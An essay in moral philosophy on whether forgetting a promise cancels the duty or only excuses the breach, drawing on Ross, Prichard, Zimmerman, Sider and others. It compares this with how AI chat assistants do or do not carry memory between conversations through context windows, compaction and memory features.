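# Forgotten promises, amnesia and AI systems that start each conversation without memory

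## Promises, excuses and what an AI system remembers between conversations

Forgetting is a common way to break a promise, and moral philosophers disagree about whether it ends the duty to keep it. Some hold that people cannot have a duty they have no means of knowing about. Others hold that the duty remains even if they do not know about it, and that their ignorance at most excuses the failure. The same question now arises for AI chat systems, which can write "I will do that" and may have no record of it when the user starts a new conversation.

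On Monday Ruth tells her neighbour Daniel that she will drive him to the station at seven on Thursday morning. She forgets, and at seven on Thursday she is asleep. Also on Monday, a man works on a grant application with a chat assistant, which ends its last reply by promising to go through the budget with him on Thursday, before he submits the application. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and pastes in the final draft. Nothing in the text the system now receives mentions Monday or the budget, and it replies with only a few comments on his prose. Neither Daniel nor the applicant got the help he had reason to count on. Whether anyone has wronged them depends partly on what a promise is and partly on what exactly is lost when a memory is lost.

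### What a promise is, and who can end it

We acquire many special duties without meaning to. Someone who dents a neighbour's car, for example, owes him a repair. Promises differ, as Ross (1930) pointed out in *The Right and the Good*, because the person who makes one intends to put herself under an obligation. Ross also counted implicit promises, meaning conduct that deliberately leads another person to rely on us. Ruth therefore makes a promise if she says "I'll drive you" and means Daniel to count on it, even if she never uses the word "promise".

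The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that the person who makes a promise (the promisor) owes the resulting duty only to the person who receives it (the promisee), whereas we owe it to everyone not to injure them. Promissory duties are also voluntary. Most theories add that the promisee must accept the promise, or at least not refuse it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which one cannot give to someone who will not take it. Joseph Raz thought talk of acceptance a little exaggerated. If a visitor tells a hospital patient that he will come again tomorrow and the patient says nothing, the visitor has still promised, because the patient could have released him from it and did not.

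Philosophers call letting someone off a promise "release". They disagree about why promises bind (some point to the promisor's power to bind herself, others to the social practice of promising or the expectations she raises), but they agree on a good deal about release. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that a promise gives the promisee "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over what the promisor does in the matter. T. M. Scanlon's principle of fidelity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, requires the promisor to perform "unless B consents" to her not doing so, where B is the promisee. David Owens holds that only the promisee has the power to end the obligation.

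There are marginal exceptions. Sakharova (2024), in *(Mis)Understanding Correlativity in Contractual Relations*, collects statements of this kind and disputes them for contracts. In the common law, one party cannot end the other's contractual duty just by saying so, because a binding release needs a deed or something given in return. Even outside the law, a few promises seem impossible to waive. Pruss (2015) gives the example of a manager who promises to fire an employee the next time he is inexcusably late for an important meeting, a promise that would be pointless if the employee could waive it.

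Neither exception helps Ruth. Only Daniel can release her from her promise, so she can't release herself by forgetting it, just as she can't by deciding to stay in bed. If forgetting ends her duty, it must do so for some other reason.

A duty to keep a promise may also end without the promisee releasing the promisor. *The Point of Promises*, by Riedener and Schwind, argues that someone who promises also communicates, explicitly or through context, a reason for doing the thing for the promisee's sake. The paper calls this reason the point of the promise and holds that the duty ends when the reason disappears. In one example, Leo promises a model ship to Karen, who collects them. Karen then loses all interest and sells her collection, but still asks for the ship because she wants kindling. Leo no longer owes it to her, even though she hasn't released him from the promise. This case differs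 from forgetting, which is a change in the promisor rather than in the promisee's situation.

### Cancelled, justified, excused, or only less blameworthy

Suppose Ruth's car does not come at seven. "You can't hold it against her" might be true for different reasons, and the reason matters to Daniel because it determines what he can still ask of her. Remaining duties are those that survive a breach, such as explaining, apologising, keeping the promise late or paying compensation.

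| Verdict | What happened | Did Ruth have the duty at seven? | Blame | Remaining duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled obligation | On Wednesday Daniel rang to say that his sister would take him | No | None | None |
| Justified breach | Ruth came across an injured cyclist and drove her to hospital | Yes, but a more urgent duty outweighed it | None | An explanation, and some effort to make it up to Daniel |
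| Excused breach | A network fault had put her phone an hour slow, and she had no reason to doubt it | Yes | None | An explanation, an apology, and a later lift if that is still any use |
| Breach with reduced blame | She forgot, after four nights up with a sick child | Yes | Some, though less than if she had not bothered | The same, with an apology that admits fault |

Ross explains how Ruth can owe Daniel something even after rescuing a cyclist. He distinguishes what he called a prima facie duty, which holds unless something weightier opposes it, from what a person ought to do all things considered. A weightier duty overrides the duty to keep a promise but does not remove it. In his view, someone who breaks a promise in order to relieve distress has no cause for shame, but she does feel compunction, and she recognises a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee" for breaking it.

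The remaining duties vary with the promise. A father who promised his children he would quit smoking, and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party, owes them an apology and must also not smoke from then on. A wife who promised fidelity and ruined the marriage with a long affair owes an apology and perhaps reparation, but she need not stay celibate after the separation. Riedener and Schwind, who give these examples, explain the difference by whether the promise still has a point. The children still have an interest in their father's health, while the marriage is over. Daniel's case depends on why he was travelling. If he needed to catch the only train that would get him to a job interview, a lift at eight is no use to him, but if he was going to see his mother, Ruth should still drive him.

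None of this depends on blame. Riedener and Schwind also imagine that Norah has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but a third person takes it from her room and doesn't bring it back until Sunday. The delay is not Norah's fault, but she must still hand the book over on Sunday. Cancellation and excuse differ in practice in the same way. Ruth is equally blameless whether Daniel has released her or her phone has misled her, but he has grounds to complain or ask for a lift only in the second case.

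Philosophers disagree about the excused breach more than about the other verdicts. *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* (Bruno 2022) describes as standard the view that a person is fully excused when she acted wrongly but is not at all culpable, and partially excused when some blame remains. Ignorance is the usual example. Suppose Iggy puts sugar in a friend's coffee, and neither he nor anyone in his position could have known that the sugar contained poison. On the standard view, he did wrong but no one should blame him. Bruno disputes this, arguing that if facts beyond a person's reach cannot determine what she ought to do, then Iggy did nothing wrong and needs no excuse. Ross took the other side in 1930, holding that a person who later learns the full facts will say that a different act was the right one, but that she is not to blame for what she did. A promisor who has completely forgotten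 is ignorant of the commitment itself, so much of the argument about forgotten promises depends on whether Bruno or Ross is right.

### Ways of not remembering

"I forgot" can describe several conditions. Psychology textbooks divide the life of a memory into encoding (when the brain first forms it), storage and retrieval. Xu, Prat and colleagues (2025) note in *Default mode network connectivity predicts individual differences in long-term forgetting* that an observer infers forgetting only from a failed retrieval, which does not show which stage failed.

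Ruth's memory may be intact but inaccessible, in which case seeing Daniel's suitcase in the hall on Wednesday evening would have brought it back. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, thinks this kind of forgetting is much more common than the kind where the memory trace has decayed and no cue can restore it. In the more common kind, something learned earlier or later interferes with recall, and a suitable cue can restore the memory. A person usually cannot tell which kind has happened to her. The tip-of-the-tongue experience, where a name won't come to mind and then later does, unprompted, is familiar evidence that failing to recall something need not mean the memory is lost. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* makes the stronger claim that such a failure is not even a likely sign of permanent loss.

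Researchers have not settled how much everyday forgetting is loss of the memory and how much is blocked access to it. Xu and colleagues tried to separate the two by having 33 students learn Swahili words, estimating how fast each student forgot them, and comparing the estimates with brain scans taken some months earlier. Connections between a network that is active at rest and the brain's sensory areas predicted the speed of forgetting well (a correlation of 0.77). The researchers took this as support for the theory that stored memories decay, because if the problem were blocked access, they would have expected the regions that control retrieval to matter most. But the sample is small, and a difference between people is weak evidence about what happened to any one memory. Nobody can inspect Ruth's brain to find out whether it still stores a memory of Monday's conversation.

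Perhaps Ruth was on the telephone when Daniel asked, and nodded without hearing the question. This differs from forgetting a promise, because it is doubtful that she made one at all. Riedener and Schwind think it plausible that a promisor has to promise knowingly. Daniel had every reason to take the nod for a yes, and he may well have a grievance, but it would be about the nod rather than a broken promise.

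Injury and illness produce larger gaps. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before the damage, and anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new ones after it. They often occur together. *Remote Memory in Epilepsy* recounts the case of H.M., who had parts of both temporal lobes removed in 1953 to treat epilepsy, which left him with severe anterograde and moderate retrograde amnesia. Retrograde loss commonly depends on a memory's age. According to *Memory and Self*, very old information largely survives, while the period just before the injury suffers most. A head injury is therefore more likely to erase a promise made last week than a wedding vow made thirty years ago. Anterograde amnesia affects promises made after the damage, which the patient may well have fully understood when making them.

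A person can also lose the memory of an event but still know, or relearn, that it happened. *Episodic Autobiographical Memory Impairment and Differences in Pronoun Use* describes CC, a 42-year-old man whose memory trouble began a few days after a general anaesthetic. He could not recall his school years or his wedding, but he knew some facts about his life, such as his military service and his parents' divorce. He could relearn others, and he managed at work with notes and help from colleagues. Someone in CC's position cannot remember making his wedding vows but can still find out that he made them. Saying that he "has forgotten his promise" could mean either that he cannot recall making it or that he does not know he made it, and knowing is generally enough to keep a promise.

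### Weights, context window and external memory

A chat assistant is a product that a company builds around a large language model. The model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns probabilities for the next one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numerical values set by training. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) distinguishes three places where such a product can hold information, and attributes much of the confusion about what chatbots "remember" to people mixing up the three.

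The weights themselves contain a compressed and lossy version of the training data. They stay fixed while people use the model, and that is all that the common description of these systems as "stateless" properly means. The grant applicant's conversation on Monday leaves them exactly as they were. (A company may later use its chat logs to train further models, but this is hardly a way of getting a message to Thursday.)

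The context window is the text that the model can take into account while producing its next output. Even within a single conversation, continuity comes from this text. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) explains that the software around the model keeps the transcript and sends it back with every new message, so the running exchange the user sees reaches the model as a document that gets longer each time. One running conversation or task is called an instance. A new instance has the same weights as the last, provided the company has not changed the model, and whatever context the product supplies.

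External memory consists of records outside the model, such as saved notes, user profiles, old transcripts and searchable documents. The model can use these records only when the product puts some part of them into the context window. So, according to Lin, it is more useful to ask where a product stores a piece of information and when it reuses it than to ask whether "the model remembers me."

Context windows also fill up. In March 2026 Waites put their usual size at 200,000 tokens and the largest at perhaps a million, with an academic paper taking about 10,000. Many products respond with compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary so work can continue. Waites built a version in which a second program watches the token count, pauses the agent (a model set up to carry out tasks), has a language model summarise its context, replaces the context with the summary and lets the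 agent resume. In a test, the summariser took in 3,404 tokens and produced 541. Waites then asked the agent whether it had undergone compaction. It answered no and described the summary as a briefing from the start of the session. After Waites added a line giving the number of compactions so far, the agent answered correctly.

That is one demonstration with one agent, but any summary leaves out some detail. Waites imagines a user who mentions a gambling problem at the start and then talks about sport for four hours, after which the summaries mention only the sport. A promise from the first ten minutes could be lost in the same way, even though the user has never closed the conversation. One remedy is pinning, which keeps a chosen passage word for word through each compaction.

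### Memory features in 2026

Starting each conversation without memory is now one of several ways to set up an AI system. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory in February 2024, and Willison, in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, has followed the feature and its rivals since. In the first version, the model could save facts about the user, the product inserted them into later conversations, and the user could read and delete them. In spring 2025 ChatGPT also began to draw automatically on earlier conversations, and that August users gained the option to limit this to a single project. When Willison described Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in September 2025, it started each conversation with nothing from earlier ones but had two tools for searching old chats when the user asked. Anthropic had just added a standing summary for business customers, which users could view and edit. By March 2026 it also let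 users import memories from a competitor's service.

Programmers who build their own agents have finer control. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a test release in which agents store memories as files that persist between sessions. Several agents can share a store, and some can have read-only access. The developer can export the files, restore an earlier version or remove content, and a log records which session each memory came from. The deployer, meaning the company or person who sets up the system, therefore largely controls what such an agent has stored.

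An AI system can remember earlier conversations without remembering what it promised in them. Willison reports that Shlok Khemani reverse-engineered ChatGPT's memory as it worked in September 2025 and found that the history of recent conversations it added to a new one included the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Willison was pleased because a conversation that had gone wrong would be less likely to spoil the next. But for the grant applicant, Thursday's context could include any request he made about the budget on Monday and would leave out the reply that promised to deal with it. Claude's search of old chats might have found the whole exchange if he had thought to ask for it.

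## The book promised to a friend: does ignorance of a duty cancel it?

W. D. Ross used the example of someone who has promised to return a book to a friend to ask whether duty depends on what actually happens to the book or on what the promisor thinks will happen. Within nine years he had given both answers. The promisor in his example posts the book, carefully or carelessly, and knows all along that he promised to return it. If he had forgotten the promise, Ross's two answers would lead to opposite verdicts.

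Suppose that on a Monday Ruth borrows a book from Daniel and promises to return it by Friday. In one version she forgets by accident. She has a busy week, the book sits on a shelf in her study, and Friday passes without her thinking of it. In the other version she forgets on purpose. She would like to keep the book, so on Tuesday she deletes the reminder from her phone, puts the book in a box in the attic and counts on her bad memory to do the rest. By Friday she remembers neither the promise nor the trick. (People can seldom forget something just by deciding to, but they can get rid of whatever would have reminded them.)

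### Only the book's arrival counts

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross held the objective view that what a person ought to do depends on the facts, whether or not she knows them. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, quotes a consequence that Ross called "curious". The promisor has done his duty if the book arrives and has not done it if the book gets lost, no matter how carefully or carelessly he packed it.

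Ross defended this in two ways. He argued that duty and moral goodness are different, so a careful sender whose parcel disappears may have acted well and still failed to do what he ought. He also argued that if a carelessly sent parcel arrives, nobody thinks the sender must post another copy, but a careful sender must replace a parcel that goes missing. Ross inferred that the careless sender had done his duty and the careful one had not yet done his.

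On this view, Ruth's duty does not depend on whether she remembers the promise. She made it, Daniel has not released her from it, and the book is in her house. By midnight on Friday she has broken a duty in both versions, and they differ only in how badly she behaved. She could also have kept the promise without remembering it, if on Thursday she had cleared her shelves, seen Daniel's name inside the cover and dropped the book through his door.

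### Prichard's argument and Ross's conversion

Ross changed his mind in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). In the chapter *The General Nature of What Is Right* he credits the change to "Duty and Ignorance of Fact", a lecture that H. A. Prichard gave in 1932 and that Prichard (2002) reprints. Ross thought its reasoning conclusive and set it out step by step:

1. A moral rule tells us to bring about a change in something. Telling the truth, for example, means causing another person to have a true opinion about what we believe.
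2. We can bring about such changes only indirectly, by making sounds, say, or marks on paper, so the result is never wholly our doing.
3. A rule therefore applies to someone only if her situation contains something that she could change in the required way, and only if an act within her power would in fact change it.
4. She may not know whether there is anything to change (a son may not know that his parents are in need), and she never strictly knows that her act will have the effect. At most she thinks it likely.
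5. So if duties depend on these facts, nobody ever knows that she has a particular duty.

Prichard found other awkward results. Nobody could act from the knowledge that something was her duty, and an act she believed to be wrong might turn out to have been obligatory. The alternative was the subjective view, that a person's duty depends on what she believes about the facts.

To choose between the two views, Prichard compared them with what we ordinarily think. Almost everyone thinks that a driver coming out of a side road ought to slow down, even if the main road turns out to be empty. On the objective view, he has this duty only if there is traffic on the main road, so if he finds it empty he should conclude that he had no duty to slow down. Prichard admitted that some of our habits favour the objective view. When we want a man to vote differently, we try to show him that he is wrong about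 how the candidates will behave. But once the argument is over, we think that what he ought to do depends on what he now believes, whether or not we have persuaded him.

It may still seem odd that what someone thinks about an act could make it a duty. Prichard replied that, strictly speaking, our duty is only to set ourselves to bring something about. Someone who has become paralysed without knowing it makes the same effort to move his hand as he would have made before, and only that effort is his own doing. Prichard also argued that having an obligation is a fact about a person rather than a property of an act, so it can depend on her state of mind. Ross accepted both points. On this view, the promisor's duty is to try to get the book to his friend by whatever means he thinks likely to work.

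Ross then let duty depend on the person's moral opinions as well as her opinions about the facts. He reasoned that we can have a duty to do something only if we can do it knowing, or at least believing, that it is our duty. On Friday Ruth has no opinion about returning the book, so she can't return it believing that it is her duty. If Ross's later theory is right, she therefore has no duty to return it, in the case of the trick with the attic as well as the busy week. Ross did not draw this conclusion himself. He allowed that we may blame a person for earlier acts that dulled her sense of what she ought to do, so he could soften the conclusion by pointing to Tuesday, when Ruth still knew about the promise and acted against it.

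Prichard's best example helps the forgetful promisor less than it seems to. It shows that the driver in the side road can have a duty to slow down because he thinks something may be coming, even if the road is empty. It doesn't show that a driver without that thought escapes the duty when the road is busy. A driver who pulls out at full speed because traffic hasn't crossed his mind is more like Ruth, and it is hard to believe he has no duty to slow down.

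Zimmerman objects that, on the subjective view, someone who never thought any act suitable to her situation would have no obligations in it, and a vile act would become right as soon as the agent believed it was. Ross argued that failing to do one's duty seems to call for blame, and that we do not blame people for acting on an honest mistake about what their duty is. Zimmerman replies that this argument leaves out excuses. A forgetful promisor who says "I'm sorry, it went clean out of my head" seems to be offering one.

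### What the evidence supports

Zimmerman does not go back to the objective view either, because he thinks a case adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson refutes it. A doctor driving to a patient comes to a fork with three routes. She knows that route A takes thirty minutes and that one of the other two, B and C, takes twenty-five minutes while the other takes two hours, but she doesn't know which is which. In fact B is the fast one. On the objective view she ought to take B, yet doing so would recklessly risk the patient's health to save five minutes. She ought to take A, even though she knows it is not the quickest.

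Zimmerman concludes that duty depends on the evidence available to a person. This differs from the subjective view because the doctor ought to choose A even if she has not worked out that it is the sensible choice. Her duty depends on what she would be justified in thinking. The promisor ought therefore to do whatever gives him the best prospect of getting the book to his friend by Friday. If he uses the delivery firm that all the evidence favours and the firm loses the parcel, he has done his duty. The friend loses out, but nobody has violated his rights. If the promisor then learns that the parcel is lost, the new evidence gives him a duty to try again.

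Whether Ruth has a duty on Friday therefore depends on what counts as available evidence, which Zimmerman leaves open. When she forgets by accident, there may be an unread reminder on her phone, and Daniel's name is inside the book on her shelf. She may also still have the memory and lack only a cue. If evidence is available whenever she could easily get it, her duty stands even though she never thinks of it. If she must be able to recall the evidence unprompted, the duty lapses until something reminds her.

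When Ruth forgets on purpose, she has got rid of most of the evidence. Zimmerman points out that people can affect what evidence they will have, so they can have duties about it. The doctor, for example, may have had a duty to find out earlier where the roadworks were. But if she reaches the fork without knowing, she still ought to take A. By the same reasoning, Ruth did wrong on Tuesday when she deleted the reminder and hid the book, but by Friday she may have no duty to return it.

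Riedener and Schwind also tie a promisor's duty to evidence, but they give more weight to the promisee. In one of their examples, Rose and Sam are both devout Christians when Rose promises to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul. Rose then reads Feuerbach, becomes an atheist and decides that baptism is pointless. She still owes Sam her help if he could know all of Feuerbach's arguments and still reasonably believe that baptism would be good for his daughter. So a change in the promisor's own beliefs does not automatically end the duty. Daniel has every reason to think that Ruth should bring his book back, but Riedener and Schwind consider what the promisee could reasonably believe *given the promisor's evidence*. If Ruth's evidence no longer includes the promise, then on their view it may not bind her.

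### The burnt will

According to the access principle, as Sider states it in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations* (1995), an act is obligatory only if the agent can know that it is. Sider is replying to Sorensen's *Unknowable Obligations* (1995), which begins with a case involving two buttons. One will destroy the city of Greensboro, the other will save it, and doing nothing will also destroy it. You can't tell which button is which. Sorensen says that you ought to push the one that saves the city, and then asks whether you have an obligation to.

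Sider is drawn to the answer no. Someone who pushed the wrong button could say that she had no way of knowing, and if that excuse is as good as it seems, it is hard to see what she did wrong. An opponent can reply that she did something wrong but is not to blame. That reply relies on a different principle, that an act is *blameworthy* only if the agent could have known it would be. Sider thinks something like this principle is true. He also defends the access principle, but without committing to it, because he is unsure whether every wrong act is blameworthy.

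Sorensen's best-known objection concerns an heir who suspects that her parents' will requires her to give part of her inheritance to charity. Only the will could give her this duty. She burns the will without reading it. She can now never find out whether she had to donate, so if the access principle is true, she has no duty to donate. The principle therefore seems to imply that anyone could escape a duty by taking care not to learn about it.

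Sider accepts that the heir has no duty to donate after the fire. He argues that it would be objectionable to say that she had no duty to donate beforehand, or that she was free to burn the will, but the access principle implies neither. Before the fire she could have read the will, and she could also have known that she ought not to burn it. She did wrong by burning the will, so we are right to think that she behaved badly.

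Sorensen replies that the heir might first have arranged not to know that burning the will was wrong. Sider answers that arranging this would then have been the wrong act. If she had kept herself ignorant of that too, she would have committed a still earlier wrong, and so on. Sorensen objects that a breach ten stages back would be too esoteric to explain how badly the heir had behaved. Sider doubts that anyone can describe ten such stages. Before any of the scheming, the heir had an ordinary duty to donate the money.

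Sider rejects a seemingly easier way to stop the heir from escaping her duty, which is to say that a duty need only have been knowable at some time. Under this weaker rule, the heir who burned the will would still have to donate, because she could have read it first. Sider's objection is a different case, in which the heir could read the will today but innocently decides to wait until tomorrow, and an accident destroys it that night. The weaker rule would still require her to donate, just because she had a few hours in which she could have read it. Sider thinks she does nothing wrong by keeping the money.

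The difference between the two rules matters especially for promises, because people normally know what they are promising when they promise it. If a duty only had to be knowable once, forgetting would never end it. On the stricter rule that Sider prefers, Ruth has a duty on Friday only if she can know about it on Friday. Sider sets aside the vagueness of "can know", but it matters a good deal here. When Ruth forgets by accident, she could find out about the promise by looking at her phone or ringing Daniel. If that is enough, the access principle leaves most everyday forgotten promises in force. If she must also have some reason to look, many of them lapse, perhaps without anyone having done anything wrong.

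When Ruth forgets on purpose, her position on Tuesday is like the heir's just before the fire. She has a duty to return the book and a duty not to destroy her means of remembering to return it. If she leaves herself no way to remember, then by Friday she has no duty to return the book, and her only wrong is what she did on Tuesday.

I find this hard to accept about Ruth, though it may be right about the heir. The heir never knew what the will said, and perhaps it did not mention charity. Ruth knew what she had promised, and Daniel still knows. Only he can release her, yet by hiding the book and deleting the reminder she would have ended the duty without asking him. Sider could reply that this is a poor sort of release, since she had to do something wrong to get it. But Daniel's complaint is that she did not return his book, and on Sider's account he can complain only that she hid it and deleted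 the reminder.

*Excuses and ‘“Ought” Implies “Can”’* (1975) makes a similar point about someone who takes on an obligation to play tennis though he suspects he won't be able to meet it. If his excuse for not turning up removed the obligation, we could blame him for taking it on but not for failing to play. The paper rightly treats this as odd.

### Does "ought implies can" help?

Ruth might say that she couldn't have returned the book because she had forgotten about it. Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she is unable to do. If a fire had destroyed the book on Wednesday, she could not have returned it on Friday. But after forgetting, she was still able to take the book off a shelf and carry it to Daniel's house, and she would have done so at once if he had rung.

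*Excuses and ‘“Ought” Implies “Can”’* argues that Prichard stretches the principle too far. It holds that the principle is false where "can" means anything other than physical possibility, because excuses are not meant to remove obligations. In a note, the paper credits the philosopher Terence Penelhum with a more natural way to put the excuse of a son who did not know that his parents needed help. The son would say that he could have helped them but didn't because he did not know, and that they should therefore not blame him.

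Ruth could try saying that she was unable to remember. Nobody can bring back a memory just by deciding to, but Zimmerman argues that a duty requires only partial control over what one does. If it required complete control, we would have no duties, since even making an effort depends on things we did not bring about, such as having been born. People have partial control over what they will remember because they can write things down and set alarms. Ruth could have done either on Monday, making it likely that she would remember on Friday.

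A stricter version of the principle would help Ruth more. Zimmerman holds that we can have a direct duty to do something only if we can do it *intentionally*. He needs this condition for a case in which someone has promised to return a book in the best condition possible and must choose between three delivery firms. Firm A will deliver the book in fairly good condition. One of the other two will deliver it in better condition and the other will mangle it, but the promisor can't tell which is which. He could pick the best firm by luck, but he couldn't keep his promise intentionally, because he doesn't know how. Similarly, on Friday Ruth can intentionally return a book to Daniel, but she can't intentionally keep her promise, because she doesn't know that she made one.

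Whether this frees her depends on how we describe her duty. She can't intentionally keep a promise she has forgotten, but she can still return the book. Her duty seems better described as a duty to return the book, because Daniel lent it to her and wants it back, and it makes no difference to him whether she has the promise in mind when she brings it. Zimmerman himself says that his condition is plausible rather than self-evident. And if "can" includes knowing about the duty, "ought implies can" becomes the access principle and needs the same defence.

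### The morning after

On Saturday Daniel rings to ask for his book, and Ruth remembers. Almost everyone would expect her to apologise and bring it round. If she had a duty on Friday and broke it, she would owe him both, as people usually do after a breach. But if forgetting cancelled the duty, she didn't break it, and it is less clear why she owes him anything.

Someone who thinks that forgetting cancels the duty can explain the late return. One reason for it is that the book belongs to Daniel, which has nothing to do with promising. But if Ruth had promised him a jar of her own jam by Friday, we would still expect her to bring it on Saturday. Zimmerman's account of the lost parcel suggests that she acquires the duty again, because Daniel still wants the jam and she now has evidence that she promised it. On this account, forgetting suspends a duty until the promisor is reminded, whereas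 release ends it for good. I think this is the best form of the cancellation view. It also explains why a reminder would make no difference if Daniel had rung on Thursday to say that he didn't want the jam.

The apology is harder to explain, but people sometimes apologise when they have broken no duty. Someone who spills wine because another guest knocked her arm will say sorry and offer to clean the rug. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, describes an apology as an expression of regret that commits the speaker to taking responsibility in some way. Ruth can regret that Daniel went without his book. If she was careless on Monday, or hid the book on Tuesday, she can also apologise for that.

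Forgiveness does not settle whether Ruth's ignorance cancelled her duty. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues that breaking a binding promise wrongs the promisee, which is why the promisor can ask for forgiveness and the promisee can give it. This suggests that if Daniel can forgive Ruth for Friday, she wronged him then. But forgiving someone means giving up blame, and Owens accepts that a promisor may have an excuse. If Ruth's forgetting was wholly innocent, Daniel has little to forgive even if she did break a duty. If she was partly at fault, he may be forgiving her for what she did earlier in the week.

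A better test is who should bear the cost. Suppose Daniel needed the book to teach a class early on Saturday. He couldn't reach Ruth on Friday night, so he bought another copy for thirty pounds. If she still had a duty to return the book by Friday, he had to buy the copy because she broke that duty, and she should offer to pay. If her duty was suspended until Saturday, she wasn't breaking any duty to him when he bought it. Ringing her the next day may restore her duty to return the book, but it can't change whether she broke a duty the night before.

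I think most of us would expect Ruth to offer the whole thirty pounds, and to do so because she had promised. A defender of suspension might say that she should share the cost anyway, as decent people do after an accident, but the natural explanation for our expecting more is that she had the duty all along.

The evidence-based view is still an attractive account of how Ruth should decide what to do on Friday, because she can't consider a promise she doesn't know she made. One way to keep this view while holding that the promise still binds her is to distinguish what she ought to do from what she owes Daniel. Owens quotes Hart, who saw no contradiction in saying that I have an obligation to someone to do something and yet ought not to do it. Hart and Owens are discussing obligations that conflict with other considerations, as when Ruth stopped for the injured cyclist, but the distinction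 also fits forgetting. Given what Ruth knows on Friday evening, it may be reasonable for her to stay at home, even though she may still owe Daniel his book.

Zimmerman would object to using two notions here. He thinks that a person who wonders what she ought to do is asking a single question, and that telling her she ought to do one thing in one sense and something else in another doesn't help. This is a fair point about someone deciding what to do. But when Daniel rings on Saturday, he wants to know what Ruth owed him, not what it was reasonable for her to decide. What she owed him depends on what she promised and whether he released her. For ordinary forgotten promises, then, it seems better to say that forgetting can excuse a breach than that it cancels the duty. How far it excuses Ruth depends on whether she was to blame for forgetting.

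### What theories of promising imply

What forgetting does to a promise may also depend on why promises bind in the first place.

T. M. Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise in terms of assurance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his principle applies when one person intentionally leads another to expect that she will do something, knows that he wants to be assured of it, aims to give him that assurance, and has good reason to think she has succeeded. Each must also understand the other's intentions. Ruth met these conditions on Monday, and forgetting later does not change that. The principle therefore requires her to return the book unless Daniel consents to her not doing so or she has a special justification. Forgetting is not consent, and it doesn't seem to be a justification either, because it gives her no reason to keep the book.

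Scanlon's reason for the principle fits forgetting less well. He bases promissory duties on a more general duty not to manipulate people unfairly, so breaking a promise is much like deceiving someone. Ruth does something like this to Daniel if she deliberately makes herself forget. But if she meant what she said on Monday and forgot during a busy week, she has let him down without deceiving him.

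Scanlon's theory also has trouble with promisors whom nobody believes. He discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep them. Ruth would be in the same position if she were notorious for forgetting. If her duty depended on whether Daniel actually felt assured, her reputation would free her from her promises, which can't be right.

Raz and Owens think promising uses a normative power, the ability to create a duty by communicating the intention to do so. Raz values this power because it gives people more control over their lives and makes cooperation easier. Owens thinks we also want authority over what others do, for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me. On either account, Ruth's duty should survive her forgetting. Nobody could plan around a promise that ended whenever the person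 who made it forgot, and Daniel would have little authority over Ruth if she could end it by losing her memory of Monday. He can still use that authority on Thursday by ringing to remind her.

On Rawls's theory, promising is a social practice defined by rules, much as baseball is. The main rule is that someone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, "unless certain excusing conditions obtain". People who benefit from a just practice of this kind must follow its rules, because otherwise they would take advantage of those who do. Rawls says little about what the excusing conditions are, but because he puts them inside the rule, an excusing condition would cancel the duty to do X. Whether forgetting cancels the duty therefore depends on the practice's rules. A practice in which forgetting always did so would be much less useful, and it would reward people for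 not writing things down. But one could imagine a just practice that made an exception for someone who lost her memory through illness.

Forgetting poses the hardest problem for Liberman's theory, because she bases the duty to keep a promise on a state of mind. She argues that anyone who promises to do something expresses a resolution to do it, on condition that the promisee accepts. A resolution, in her sense, is an intention that is especially resistant to revision, and having one commits a person to acting on it. Someone who publicly expresses a state of mind must act as that state requires, whether or not she is really in it, so a promisor ought to do what she promised. The question is whether the promisor still has that duty if she has forgotten the resolution by the time she was supposed to act on it.

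Liberman does not say whether forgetting a resolution ends the duty, but her reasons for thinking that resolutions commit us suggest that it might. In her example, a man who always eats pizza resolves to have Thai food for lunch to try something new, but then has pizza because it is easier. She argues that he is irrational because he cares about trying new food and undermines his own plan for no good reason. If he instead has pizza because he has completely forgotten the resolution, he has failed to carry out his plan but has not gone back on it, and it is much less clear that he is irrational. If a forgotten resolution no longer commits him to anything, and a promise takes its force from the resolution it expresses, then a forgotten promise may not bind either.

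Liberman's best reply is that a promise binds even someone who makes it insincerely, and she must act as if she had resolved to do what she said. It would be strange if Ruth, who was sincere on Monday, were less bound on Friday than a liar would be. Liberman's reason for holding liars to their word also applies to forgetting. We can't read each other's minds, so we have to be able to rely on what people say when we make plans. Daniel can't see that Ruth has forgotten, just as he couldn't have seen a lie. Ruth's resolution was also conditional on Daniel's acceptance, which in Liberman's view gives him partial control over the plan.

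This reply probably preserves Ruth's duty, but once she has forgotten, the explanation for it depends less on what a resolution requires of her and more on what is fair to Daniel. That brings the theory closer to Scanlon's.

In another of Liberman's examples, much less is at stake than in Daniel's case. Two strangers are stuck on a delayed plane, and one promises the other that she will write a bad review of the airline. The other passenger will never know whether she does, and the review will make no difference to the airline. Liberman thinks she has a real but weak duty to write it. Suppose she forgets before she leaves the airport and remembers a month later. Nobody has been waiting for the review or has lost anything without it, so if she should still write it, the only reason is that she said she would.

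## The errand forgotten on the way home: is the forgetful promisor to blame?

Randy is hosting a birthday party for a close friend that day. His wife rings him at work and asks him to pick up some ingredients she needs for the cake on his way home. Only one shop in the area sells them, but his usual route goes past it, so he says he will stop there. As he is about to get into his car, a colleague calls with bad news about his job. He worries about it all the way home and drives past the shop without noticing. By the time he gets home, the shop has closed.

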